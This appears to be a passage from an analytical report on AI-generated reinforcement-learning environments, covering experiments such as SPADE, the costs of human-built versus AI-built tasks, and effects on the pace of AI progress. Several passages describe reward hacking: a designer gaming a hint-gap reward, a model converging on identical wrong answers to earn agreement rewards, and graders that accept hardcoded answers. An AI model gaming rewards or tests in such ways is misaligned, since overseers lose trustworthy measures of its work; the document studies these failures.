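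| Written advice | ALFWorld | 62.4 | 68.3 |
| Written advice | WebArena | 38.5 | 41.6 |
| Written advice | SWE-bench Verified | 49.9 | 52.6 |
| Written advice | OfficeQA | 54.4 | 56.2 |
| Written advice | SpreadsheetBench | 45.9 | 49.2 |
| RL | ALFWorld, familiar arrangements | 81.4 | 87.9 |
| RL | ALFWorld, unfamiliar arrangements | 89.6 | 88.8 |
| RL | WebShop | 66.0 | 67.4 |

In the advice experiments, the designer was the same model as the one being tested, so the gains didn't come from a stronger teacher. The evidence from RL is more limited. Training on reshaped tasks improved performance on familiar arrangements of objects but slightly reduced it on unfamiliar ones. Huang and colleagues also tested GenEnv as a source of advice for ALFWorld. It scored 62.6 per cent, hardly better than the score with the original tasks, but GenEnv was designed for training that changes a model's weights.

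Keeping the original grader avoids some of the errors found in AI-written graders, but a modification can still make a correct grader wrong. If a designer filled slot 43 at Harbour Street before the rollout began, the correct choice would become slot 44, but the grader would still accept only 43. Trial rollouts would probably expose this, because every sensible attempt would fail.

They are less likely to expose a modification that teaches a bad habit. One of the coding modifications reported a false timeout whenever the model tried to run a whole test suite, so the model learned to run individual test files. Another silently damaged files whenever the model used a common editing command. Both could teach a model to avoid tools that work well elsewhere, and an experienced programmer might have objected to them.

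Reshaping also has diminishing returns. By the third round, about a third of the coding tasks were easy enough that the model passed them on every initial rollout. The designer tried to make these harder, but its changes either had no effect or made the tasks impossible.

### One model as designer and student

In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a single model writes environments and learns to solve them, so it can improve at both together. It writes each environment as a complete Python program, with a hint that gives a useful insight but not the answer. The model then attempts the environment 16 times with the hint and at least 16 times without it.

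Part of the designer's reward is the difference between the model's average scores with and without the hint. In one environment, the average rose from 0.30 without the hint to 0.65 with it, a gap of 0.35. Trivial and impossible environments have no gap because the hint doesn't change the result. However, a designer could create a gap by leaving a necessary fact out of the prompt and putting it in the hint. The rest of the reward discourages this, since it is highest when the model succeeds 40 to 60 per cent of the time without the hint.

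SPADE also compares AI-written environments directly with RLVE's human-built ones by training the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set and testing it on eight benchmarks. Four come from Reasoning-Gym, which generates puzzles, and the others cover competition mathematics, science and programming.

| Training environments | Reasoning-Gym average | Average of the other four | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
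| None | 38.3 | 62.2 | 50.2 |
| Fixed set written by the same model | 40.4 | 62.4 | 51.4 |
| Fixed set written by GPT-5.5 | 43.6 | 62.4 | 53.0 |
| RLVE, built by people | 46.3 | 59.8 | 53.0 |
| SPADE | 51.5 | 65.1 | 58.3 |

This is good evidence that AI can write useful training environments, at least for puzzles and games. The adaptive set also beat the fixed set from GPT-5.5, a stronger designer. Most of SPADE's gain was on puzzles resembling its training games, though it also gained about three points on the other benchmarks. Its lead over RLVE was under two points with the two smaller models tested. The designer also had human help, since it used 15,000 mathematics and science documents as starting points.

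In a separate set of runs, SPADE wrote simulated software tools. The 30-billion-parameter model improved by 13.9 points on ACEBench-Agent, the benchmark most like the generated environments, and by 3.6 points on τ²-bench.

### Impossible and repetitive tasks

Even with these rewards, many of SPADE's environments were at the wrong difficulty. Late in training, the model's success rate was between 20 and 80 per cent on only about a third of them. Practice on badly chosen tasks can make a model worse. When the researchers removed both the designer's training and its memory of past environments, the student's average fell to 40.5, almost 10 points below where it had started.

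Variety was just as easy to lose. By one measure, 100 of SPADE's environments were equivalent to 68 distinct ones. Without the human-written documents, 100 environments were equivalent to only 4, and at one point the designer produced the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row.

Repetition can be hard to notice when the wording changes. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls this the "diversity illusion" and identifies it as a major cause of collapse when models train on their own problems. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) also describes problems that vary on the surface but repeat in meaning. In the experiments for *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026), the task writer stopped producing new kinds of problem early in training, around the point where earlier researchers had seen the student stop improving.

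Invalid tasks can do more damage than repetitive ones. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model write short Python programs and predict what they would print. The model got a higher reward for writing a program when its predictions failed, so it got especially high rewards for programs with unpredictable output. For example, a program that prints an unordered set of words may list them in a different order each time.

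A filter ran each program twice and rejected it if it crashed or gave different outputs. With the filter, the model's accuracy rose from about 14 per cent to between 67 and 71 per cent. Without it, accuracy fell below 1 per cent under all four reward combinations the researchers tried. Two of these rewarded the model when its rollouts agreed with one another, and it learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

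The filter also had to be fairly strict. Accuracy was still 65 per cent when the filter let through 20 per cent of the invalid programs, but it fell to 0.4 per cent when the filter let through 40 per cent. Even with a perfect filter, fewer than 1 per cent of the model's proposed tasks qualified late in training, and progress stalled. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside, which is close to what SPADE's documents provided.

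All of these systems depend on a reliable measure of success. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that without one, a task writer can't tell what the student is ready for, and may alternate between tasks that are far too easy and far too hard while favouring familiar, tidy ones. In contract drafting, for example, a model might pass only 5 per cent of the time on a liability clause because the clause is difficult or because the rubric is poorly written. An automatic difficulty setting would treat both cases the same, but a lawyer who attempts a few of the tasks can tell them apart.

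## What an AI-built environment costs and what it is worth

A lawyer who tries out training tasks may charge $400 an hour. An Agent World Model environment costs about 57 cents in model usage, or roughly 6 cents for each of its ten tasks. Human-built tasks typically sell for thousands of times as much per task. But the buyer also pays for the computing power to train on each task, which can cost more than the task itself. If the task is broken, the money spent on training is wasted, however little the task cost to build.

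### Prices for human-built work

Most contracts in this market are private, so the best available prices come from interviews and industry analysis published at the start of 2026.

| Product | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200–$2,000 | Barber and Denain |
| An especially complex software task | up to $20,000, rarely | Barber and Denain |
| A copy of a website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
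| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| A vendor's contract for one quarter | from about $300,000 to over $1 million | Barber and Denain |

The $300,000 figure comes from a single interviewee. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, so its cost is spread across them. Over 200 tasks, a $20,000 website adds $100 to the cost of each, and a $300,000 application adds $1,500. Buyers can also reuse a copy for later models. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of websites for its ChatGPT Agent product. At the usual price, these would have cost several million dollars.

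Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that customers pay four to five times as much for exclusive rights, meaning the vendor agrees not to sell the same work to anyone else.

Mechanize's tasks probably belong near the top of the range. Each takes an engineer about a week, and a base salary of $350,000 comes to $7,000 a week over a fifty-week year. That excludes bonuses, AI usage and the company's other expenses. Mechanize would have to charge well over the usual $2,000 for such a task or sell it to several customers.

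### What AI-built work costs to generate

Research projects have published their bills for model usage, which are far smaller:

| Project | Product | Model usage |
|---|---|---|
| AutoEnv | A small game world | $4.12 per theme attempted |
| Agent World Model | A simple application with ten tasks | $0.57 per application |
| SWE-smith | A bug to repair in a real Python project | about $0.05 per task |

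In AutoEnv, Zhang and colleagues report average costs of $4.33 for themes that a language model wrote alone, $3.48 for those a person had reviewed, and $4.12 overall. The overall average seems to count all 100 themes, including the 35 that failed. Dividing the $412 total by the 65 that succeeded gives about $6.34 each.

Even at $6.34, an AutoEnv environment costs about one three-thousandth as much as a $20,000 website, but the two products are very different. The 36 game worlds that Zhang and colleagues selected for their benchmark average 471 lines of code and about six possible actions. Their rules are also correct by definition. If the specification makes poison restore health, no expert can call the environment wrong, and a program can calculate the score.

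A professional task has to match real software and real professional practice. A copy of Slack should respond as Slack does, even in unusual situations. An accounting task has to follow a real convention for refunds, with realistic company records and a grader that accepts other valid methods. The price of a human-built task covers experts who know these things, as well as management, checking and the vendor's profit, none of which is included in AutoEnv's $4.12.

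Agent World Model and SWE-smith come closer to what companies buy, but Agent World Model's applications contain many bugs, and SWE-smith's realism comes from software and tests that programmers had already written. A fairer estimate for an AI-built legal task might add an hour of a lawyer's time to the cost of generating it. At $400 an hour, the task would cost about $405, which is within the ordinary range for human-built tasks.

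### Mechanize's argument about wasted compute

In August 2025, Mechanize's founders argued that developers were spending too little on each task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, start from the cost of training. Their calculation has four steps:

1. A frontier RL task then produced a transcript of about 100,000 tokens per rollout. Transcripts were growing about fivefold a year, so the average would soon reach 500,000.
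2. The company xAI charged customers $15 per million output tokens for its Grok 4 model. Computing power used for training could have earned that price instead, so a 500,000-token rollout costs $7.50.
3. With 64 rollouts per task, one training run costs 64 × $7.50 = $480 per task.
4. Developers reuse tasks in research and in later models. With five uses, each task consumes 5 × $480 = $2,400 of compute.

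Erdil and colleagues argue that data and compute are complements, so each is worth more when there is enough of the other. A developer that spends $2,400 on compute to train on a task saves little by buying a $100 task instead of a $1,000 one, and may lose much of the benefit of the compute. Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year, labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their main models and move away from automatically generated tasks and cheap contract labour.

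Mechanize sells to those labs, so it had an interest in persuading them to pay more. Its reasoning is still broadly sound, because a bad task uses as much compute as a good one, but the $2,400 figure is much less certain.

The number of rollouts may be too high. Erdil and colleagues attribute their group size of 64 to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's report gives 16. With 16, the cost falls to $120 per run and $600 over five uses.

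The price of $15 per million tokens includes the seller's profit. It is the right figure for a company that would otherwise sell the computing power, but a company with spare capacity gives up less. OpenAI's adjusted gross margin was 33 per cent in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. If a similar margin applied here, the $2,400 of tokens would cost about $1,600 to provide. But tasks that involve several agents working together could cost more than the estimate.

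The predictions have had mixed results. Early in 2026, most tasks still sold for $200 to $2,000, and labs had not given up automation. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, according to Kourabi and Patel, who expect other labs to use similar automated methods. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. Yet Google considered Mechanize's engineers valuable enough to negotiate a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. Developers seem to want both many generated tasks and a smaller supply of difficult, carefully made ones.

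### Cost per useful task

The argument is easier to test with a formula that includes both the building cost and the waste:

cost per useful task = (building cost + compute) / usable share

The usable share is the proportion of tasks that the model can learn from because they have a sound grader and suitable difficulty. Suppose a human-built task costs $1,000 and 90 per cent are usable, while an AI-built task costs $5 and 60 per cent are usable. These prices and shares are illustrative, but the $2,400 compute figure is Mechanize's.

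Human-built: ($1,000 + $2,400) / 0.90 = $3,780

AI-built: ($5 + $2,400) / 0.60 = $4,010

An AI-built task costs a two-hundredth as much to make as a human-built one, but slightly more per useful task. Dividing the total cost of an AI-built task ($2,405) by the cost per useful human-built task ($3,780) gives 0.64, so AI-built tasks are the better buy if at least 64 per cent of them are usable.

That result depends heavily on the compute estimate. The same prices and shares give:

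| Compute per task | Human-built | AI-built | Break-even usable share for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| $240 | $1,380 | $410 | 18% |
| $600 | $1,780 | $1,010 | 34% |
| $2,400 | $3,780 | $4,010 | 64% |
| $12,000 | $14,440 | $20,010 | 83% |

The $600 row uses DeepSeek-R1's group size. The $12,000 row assumes that transcripts grow another fivefold while token prices stay the same. Under these assumptions, the AI-built task is cheaper when compute costs less than about $1,985. Mechanize's estimate is only a little above that, and a smaller group or a lower compute price would reverse the result.

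As compute grows more expensive, the cost of building a task matters less, and the break-even share approaches the human-built task's 90 per cent. Erdil and colleagues are therefore right that expensive training favours reliable tasks, but it favours human labour only if people remain better than AI at making them reliable.

### Screening tasks before training

The calculation so far assumes that the developer discovers a bad task only after paying to train on it. A developer can instead try each task first and discard the bad ones. At $7.50 per rollout, 16 trial rollouts cost $120.

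Take 100 AI-built tasks, of which 60 are usable. Building them costs $500 and screening them costs $12,000. Suppose the screening catches 30 of the 40 bad tasks and keeps all the good ones. Training on the remaining 70 costs $168,000, for a total of $180,500. Divided by 60 useful tasks, that is about $3,010 each. The same procedure gives:

| Screening | Human-built | AI-built |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3,780 | $4,010 |
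| 16 trial rollouts, catching three quarters of bad tasks | $3,710 | $3,010 |
| 16 trial rollouts, catching all bad tasks | $3,640 | $2,610 |

Screening saves much more on AI-built tasks than on human-built ones because there are more failures to remove. Mistakenly discarding good tasks also adds less to the bill when the tasks are cheap. If the imperfect filter in the second row wrongly rejected a quarter of the good tasks, the cost per useful AI-built task would rise from $3,010 to $3,210. For human-built tasks, it would rise from $3,710 to $4,150, and the buyer would do better not to screen.

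Trial rollouts won't reveal a grader that accepts plausible but wrong work, so the developer may need further checks. In this example, if those checks caught every fault, the developer could spend up to about $820 checking each AI-built task before it cost more than unscreened human-built work. That would pay for about two hours of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour.

The formula also treats a bad task as merely useless, but a task that rewards cheating can do harm. If each faulty task did another $1,000 of damage, the costs without screening would be about $3,890 for human-built work and $4,680 for AI-built work. Nobody can estimate that damage precisely, but a buyer has good reason to spend more on finding graders that reward cheating than on finding impossible tasks.

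### Human-built and AI-built tasks in the same training

Useful tasks can also differ in how much they teach. After the imperfect screening, the AI-built task in the example costs 81 per cent as much as the human-built one, so it is better value only if it teaches more than 81 per cent as much. A task that cost Mechanize $7,000 in salary would need to teach considerably more. If 90 per cent of such tasks are usable and each needs $2,400 of compute, the cost is about $10,440 per useful task, or 2.6 times that of the unscreened AI-built one. Avoiding wasted compute can't justify that price by itself, so the task would have to teach something that cheaper tasks don't.

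The best evidence of what AI-built environments are worth comes from experiments that compare the same model trained on AI-built and on human-built tasks. In SPADE, environments written by GPT-5.5 raised a Qwen model's average score as much as RLVE's human-built environments did. In Self-play SWE-RL, a model trained on bugs it had invented outscored one trained on tasks that people had written or selected.

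These results are strong evidence that tasks can be useful without human authors, but they are not enough to price professional work. RLVE's environments are puzzles and exercises with answers that a program can check. The self-play model worked in repositories that people had written and installed, and some of its advantage came from generating new bugs as it improved. The experiments also did not match the two sets of tasks by total cost.

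AutoEnv's comparison of themes with and without human review concerns the cost of building environments. It does not show whether the two groups differ in their value for training, because Zhang and colleagues did not train models on each group separately.

A better experiment would give two teams the same total budget, including compute and checking, to train copies of the same model. One team would buy legal or accounting tasks from experts, while the other would generate and screen its own. Other professionals would write the final test. The experiment should also include AI-built tasks that experts had corrected, since companies are more likely to combine the two methods than to use either alone.

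### Environments in the labs' budgets

For the largest developers, environments cost much less than compute. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the next twelve months. Barber and Denain compared this with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute for research and development in 2026, and concluded that compute spending would still far exceed environment spending, even though Anthropic is smaller than OpenAI.

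The $19 billion figure is now out of date. By early 2026, OpenAI expected to spend $32 billion on training models that year and about $65 billion in 2027, according to The Decoder, citing a later report by The Information.

Anthropic's compute spending has also grown quickly. Its public filing shows $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that it spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. A $1 billion budget for environments would be about 5 per cent of the total for those nine months.

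That comparison makes spending on environments look too small, because the total includes the cost of running Claude for customers. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. The $1 billion would have been about a quarter of the spending on research and development compute. The ratio for 2026 is probably between 5 and 25 per cent, assuming Anthropic spent what it had discussed. Epoch AI's breakdown has no separate category for data, so it doesn't show how much went to environments.

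At $1,000 per task, a developer could buy a million tasks for $1 billion. Training on all of them would take another $2.4 billion of compute, by Mechanize's estimate. Even if AI made the tasks free to build, the developer would save less than a third of the combined cost. Large labs may therefore care less about the saving than about getting more suitable tasks for the compute they already plan to buy.

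### Costs that remain

Checking tasks is the hardest cost to remove. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and controlling quality is the main bottleneck. Another said the difficulty of making more tasks at the required standard limited the company's revenue. Using AI to write more tasks does not by itself solve that problem, and may make it worse by increasing the number that need checking.

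The cost depends on whether people inspect each source of tasks once or inspect every task. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 20 hours of human work on SWE-smith add 4 cents to the cost of each of its 50,137 tasks. Spending fifteen minutes on each task at the same rate would add $25 per task. Developers can't as easily spread the cost of one inspection over thousands of tasks when each case raises different questions, as in drafting contracts.

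Design staff are expensive too, but a pipeline spreads their salaries over many tasks. An engineer earning Mechanize's base salary who spends three months on a pipeline costs about $87,500. That comes to $875 per task if the pipeline produces 100 tasks, and $8.75 if it produces 10,000. Automation saves the most money when a company needs many tasks of the same general kind. For a few unusual tasks, writing them by hand may cost less than building a system to generate them.

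Developers must also run the environments and graders. Kourabi and Patel report that labs such as Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, can run more than 10,000 instances at once. Even in a small project, running environments and graders can cost more than building the environments. Agent World Model used 526 environments for training, which would have cost about $300 to generate at its average price. Its judging model cost about $1.80 per training step, or $173 for a run of 96 steps, so grading two full runs would cost more than generating the environments.

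### Vendors

Cheap AI labour threatens vendors whose main product is a copy of a website. Environment companies have hired overseas developers to copy sites such as DoorDash, according to Kourabi and Patel. A lab that can generate a similar site has little reason to pay $20,000 for it. The vendor would still have an advantage in realistic data and good tasks, which are harder to generate. Chakra Labs considers these the real product.

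Large buyers were already encouraging competition. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment vendors and wants many suppliers so that some kinds of environment become interchangeable and cheap. It is often a new vendor's first customer and sometimes advises on how to build environments. This leaves Anthropic with more suppliers to manage, and it requires most of them to use particular sandbox software. Investors' money can also hold prices down for a while, because a start-up may sell at a loss to win business.

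Automation may also reduce the premium for exclusive sales. An exclusive sale brings in four to five times the ordinary price, so a vendor would need four or five non-exclusive customers to earn as much. Most vendors have no more than three, which makes exclusivity attractive to them. But a lab gains little from exclusive rights to an environment that a rival can reproduce with a coding agent. It would still pay for a realistic scenario based on information that competitors don't have.

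Private information could therefore hold its price longer than ordinary software work. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers have acquired failed start-ups partly for their private code, which the buyers can turn into coding environments. AI can add bugs to this code or write problem statements for it, but it cannot recreate years of private development history. Detailed knowledge of how a hospital or bank works may be similarly valuable.

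Rubrics could be the next product to become cheaper. Kourabi and Patel report that The LLM Data Company is trying to have models write rubrics, and they see considerable potential in the idea. As of January 2026, however, labs still mainly used human-written material. A vendor that sells experts' time could lose routine rubric work and still be busy with disputed cases and new fields.

By the spring of 2026, cheaper AI generation did not seem to have hurt the largest suppliers of expert data or caused a general fall in spending on it. Sacra's *From Annotation To Expert Infrastructure* estimates that Handshake's gross revenue had reached an annual rate of $1.1 billion by April, and that of a smaller rival, AfterQuery, $100 million. Handshake had bought Cleanlab in January to expand into evaluations and environments. Sacra's estimates include revenue from other kinds of data work, so they don't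 show how much the companies earned from environments.

### Smaller developers

The price of building environments matters much more to a small developer. Epoch AI lists $142 million in research and development compute spending for the Chinese company MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025, and $183 million for its competitor Z.ai in the first half of that year. If MiniMax had bought 50,000 tasks at $1,000 each, the $50 million bill would have been about a third of its compute spending. SWE-smith generated a similar number of tasks for roughly $2,400 in model usage, including the estimated cost of the problem statements it did not write.

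Smaller developers often train smaller models, which cost less to run. If compute came to only $240 per task, the AI-built tasks in the earlier example would be cheaper even if just 18 per cent were usable. A developer in that position can accept many unusable tasks, as long as it keeps harmful ones out. The argument for expensive hand-built tasks is strongest for companies with the largest models and longest rollouts.

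Open collections reduce the cost further. Prime Intellect's Environments Hub lets people share environments, and the company pays bounties for new ones. Kourabi and Patel also report that Chinese investors are trying to set up local data companies that would charge less than Western suppliers. Windsurf, like Cursor, can also get training data from its customers' activity.

The leading labs will keep an advantage over small developers even when tasks are cheap. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a share sale that would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion for the company before fees. Anthropic can pay experts to correct generated tasks, run more trial rollouts and keep the improved versions private. A small developer may generate as many tasks but have too little compute to find out which ones are good.

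## What automated environment building does to the pace of AI progress

Large developers may gain more from building environments quickly than from building them cheaply. If a model can write good environments, a developer can use them to train its successor, which may then write better ones. Each turn of this proposed loop has four steps:

1. A model writes environments, tasks and graders.
2. Automatic checks or human reviewers discard the faulty ones.
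3. The developer trains a new model on the rest.
4. The new model writes better environments than the old one could.

SPADE and Self-play SWE-RL ran a version of this loop with puzzles and software bugs, but each stayed within a single training run and started from human-written material. The fourth step is less certain to work over several generations of models, because a model can get better at fixing bugs without getting better at choosing which ones are worth fixing.

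Dwarkesh Patel points out in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026) that rebuilding a complex application from scratch is also an excellent coding exercise. A model that builds a copy of Slack for others to train in could therefore learn from building it.

The loop probably has no clear starting date, as Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). AI can help people build mediocre environments before it can build high-quality ones mostly alone, so the benefit should arrive gradually. Greenblatt guessed that an engineer takes a few days to build a good new class of environments. If so, an AI system would need to complete 24-hour tasks at least 80 per cent of the time to do the job with only suggestions from people. Greenblatt expected AI to reach that level in perhaps three years.

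### How much faster the whole cycle becomes

Suppose building environments takes a share *s* of the time between one model and the next, and AI makes that part *k* times as fast. The other work still takes 1 − *s*, and the environments now take *s*/*k*. The whole cycle therefore speeds up by:

1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

With *s* = 0.3 and *k* = 10, this is 1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.03), or about 1.37. A 100-day cycle that included 30 days of environment building would shrink to 73 days. Other values give:

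| Share of the cycle spent on environments | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05× | 1.10× | 1.11× |
| 30% | 1.18× | 1.37× | 1.43× |
| 50% | 1.33× | 1.82× | 2.00× |
| 70% | 1.54× | 2.70× | 3.33× |

The time saving also shrinks quickly. If the next model makes environment building another ten times as fast, the 73-day cycle becomes 70.3 days, only 4 per cent shorter. For the cycle to keep getting shorter, the new models also have to speed up the other 70 days of work.

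Labs keep their schedules private, so any value of *s* is a guess. The value should include only work that delays the next model. If a lab builds environments while its current model is still training, its staff could spend a third of their hours on this work and delay the next model by much less than a third of the cycle.

The formula leaves out task quality. A lab with more and better tasks may get a larger improvement from each cycle as well as a shorter cycle. If each improvement were 20 per cent larger in the example above, progress would be 1.64 times as fast (1.37 × 1.2). This effect is probably more important than the time saving, since better tasks could keep helping after cycles stopped getting shorter.

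### Compute and the length of training runs

More tasks need more rollouts, and RL gets little information from each one. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* compares RL with early training on text, which gives the model a token's worth of information for every token it produces. In RL with pass-or-fail grading, the model may produce thousands or even millions of tokens before it learns whether it passed, which is one bit of information.

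Even one bit is the maximum. If the model passes a share *p* of its rollouts, the average information in a score is:

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

A single pass-or-fail score provides at most 1 bit of information on average, at a pass rate of 50 per cent. At 2 per cent, it provides about 0.14 bits. An AI builder can get closer to the 1-bit limit by keeping tasks at the right difficulty, but can't exceed it. A lab that generates ten times as many tasks still needs the compute to attempt them.

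RL has worked despite this inefficiency. Kourabi and Patel attributed major gains in 2025 to increases in RL compute. In 张's summary of a debate between three AI researchers, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the model developer Zyphra, says the single bit has an advantage because it depends only on whether the answer was right, whereas a model that learns by imitation has to match every token of an example, including unimportant ones.

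Long tasks also cause delays that extra computers can't remove. If each rollout takes eight hours and every update waits for a fresh batch, 100 updates take more than a month. A developer can reduce the waiting by training on rollouts from slightly older versions of the model, but the result of a week-long task still takes a week to arrive. These delays grow as environments come to resemble real projects.

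Millidge says that a model trained repeatedly from the same base eventually stops improving, which is why companies train new base models. Generating environments faster does little to shorten that training.

### Checking and choosing what to build

Every turn of the loop also needs sound grading. As models improve, they need harder tasks, where a small flaw in the grader can produce more false successes than real ones. A model trained on these false successes may then write the next set of graders. If it has learned to treat hardcoded answers as acceptable, it is less likely to write tests that reject them. Outside checks therefore have to improve along with the models.

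According to Millidge, a system that improves itself would have to keep setting goals, working towards them and judging the results for a long time without going off course. SPADE's designer had trouble with this on a small scale when it got stuck repeating one maze task.

Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten and took part in the same debate, distinguishes work with a measurable target from open-ended science, where nobody can specify the target in advance. O'Neill's example is Alec Radford's decision at OpenAI to train models to predict text, which led to GPT, while DeepMind was pursuing general intelligence through games. Optimizing game environments would not have led to that decision. An AI that builds environments could be very good at improving known kinds of environment and still leave people to decide when a different kind of training is needed.

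### Why tasks must be repeatable

A task can be easy to check and still be hard to train on. In the June essay, Patel argues that it must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of the model can attempt it at once from the same starting point, in a simulation that responds the same way each time. Current models need this because they learn little from each attempt.

| Work | Can a grader check the result? | Can a thousand models repeat it? |
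|---|---|---|
| Repairing a bug | Yes, with tests | Yes, in identical sandboxes |
| Ordering from an online shop | Yes | Only in a copy of the shop |
| Judging a short essay | Not reliably | Yes |
| Winning a court case | Yes, perhaps years later | No |

Patel uses the second row to explain why models had been slower to learn to use websites and office programs than to write code. He gives other reasons, including a lack of good visual training data, but considers repeatability an underrated one. People had to work hard to copy common applications, and he expects rapid progress in computer use once AI can make accurate copies itself. Automated building can help most here because it replaces this manual copying, which was the slow part of preparing the training.

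Automated environment building can help much less with the tasks in the last row. Nobody can replay a trial a thousand times to learn which argument persuaded the judge, and the same is true of starting a company or running for office. The result may take months or years, and the other people involved would behave differently the next time. A language model could play the judge, but the model in training would then learn to persuade that language model rather than a human judge.

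Labs hope that skills from repeatable tasks will carry over to this kind of work. Patel calls this an open question. He sees a discouraging hint in a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models trained on short inputs may do worse on long ones. If practice on short tasks does not fully prepare a model for long ones, practice on office tasks may not prepare it to run a business. Patel acknowledges that he may be reading too much into the remark.

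Under Patel's proposed remedy, models would learn from the work they do for customers, which now uses 30 to 50 per cent of a lab's compute without doing much to improve the model. In a speculative version he calls "dreaming", the model would build its own training environment, a simulation of a particular user's work, and practise there. EfficientZero is a precedent in games. Given two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, it would probably beat a human novice given the same time, because it plays dozens of simulated games for each real step. A company is much harder to simulate than an Atari game, and the model would learn the simulation's mistakes.

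### The gap between environments and real work

The sim-to-real gap is roboticists' term for the difference between performance in a simulator and in the real world. *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) applies the idea to office work. The robotics company Figure trained a simulated robot to walk, and the real robot then walked without further adjustment, but the same approach works less well for many other tasks. Lee thinks a similar gap helps explain why AI has changed programming and mathematics far more than law, architecture or sales, and he doesn't expect massive disruption in other professions in 2027 or 2028.

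The gap between test scores and real work could last even if AI builds environments at enormous scale. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason that superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036. Millidge described models that become extremely good at everything people put into an environment or benchmark but never generalize well enough beyond it. In that case, each new environment would fix one weakness without closing the gap elsewhere. Test scores would keep rising as AI built more environments, but the effects on real work would be much smaller.

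John Schulman of Thinking Machines agreed that something like this could happen. A new model impresses people, they use it for a month, then discover where its judgement is poor or where it can't check its own work. Those weaknesses limit how much the model can speed up the whole job. Schulman thought the cycle might repeat more times than people expect.

Millidge considers a lasting gap unlikely because models trained with RL already generalize to some extent. Results from small experiments are mixed. Training with Agent World Model improved scores on tests from other sources, while training with Endless Terminals produced large gains on its own tasks but very small ones on Terminal-Bench. Both used small models, so neither result shows what would happen if a frontier model were trained on thousands of varied environments.

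### Measured research acceleration

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at how AI affects a lab's progress. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed Anthropic's data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR took no payment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

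The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

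METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that this leaves out the compute for experiments. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to:

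labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Tripling labour alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, while tripling both labour and compute makes it three times as fast. A company whose researchers had more ideas to test would have good reason to buy more compute. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50 per cent.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a different conclusion from the same kind of arithmetic. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experiment compute matter equally in finding them, labour has to speed up by the square of that, about four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's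 estimate to roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. Tadepalli's argument would lower the estimate, because extra compute would have contributed some of the algorithmic progress.

Other figures from the labs describe how much AI their researchers use, which is easier to measure than how much faster they progress:

- Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.
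- Claude led more than 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, according to figures Patel cites.
- Patel also cites OpenAI's report that the heaviest-using tenth of its researchers went from about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000 in one summer.

In an interview with Lambert (2026), *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness*, JS Denain took the growth in spending as a sign that researchers were getting real value from the agents. But some of the growth may come from researchers moving work from ChatGPT, which the figures did not count. Denain did not consider the labs' published figures strong evidence that self-sustaining acceleration was imminent. The interview predates METR's assessment.

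In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI tools made them three times as fast at the median, but that the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times. For example, someone who builds ten environments in the time one used to take hasn't done ten times as much useful work if most go unused.

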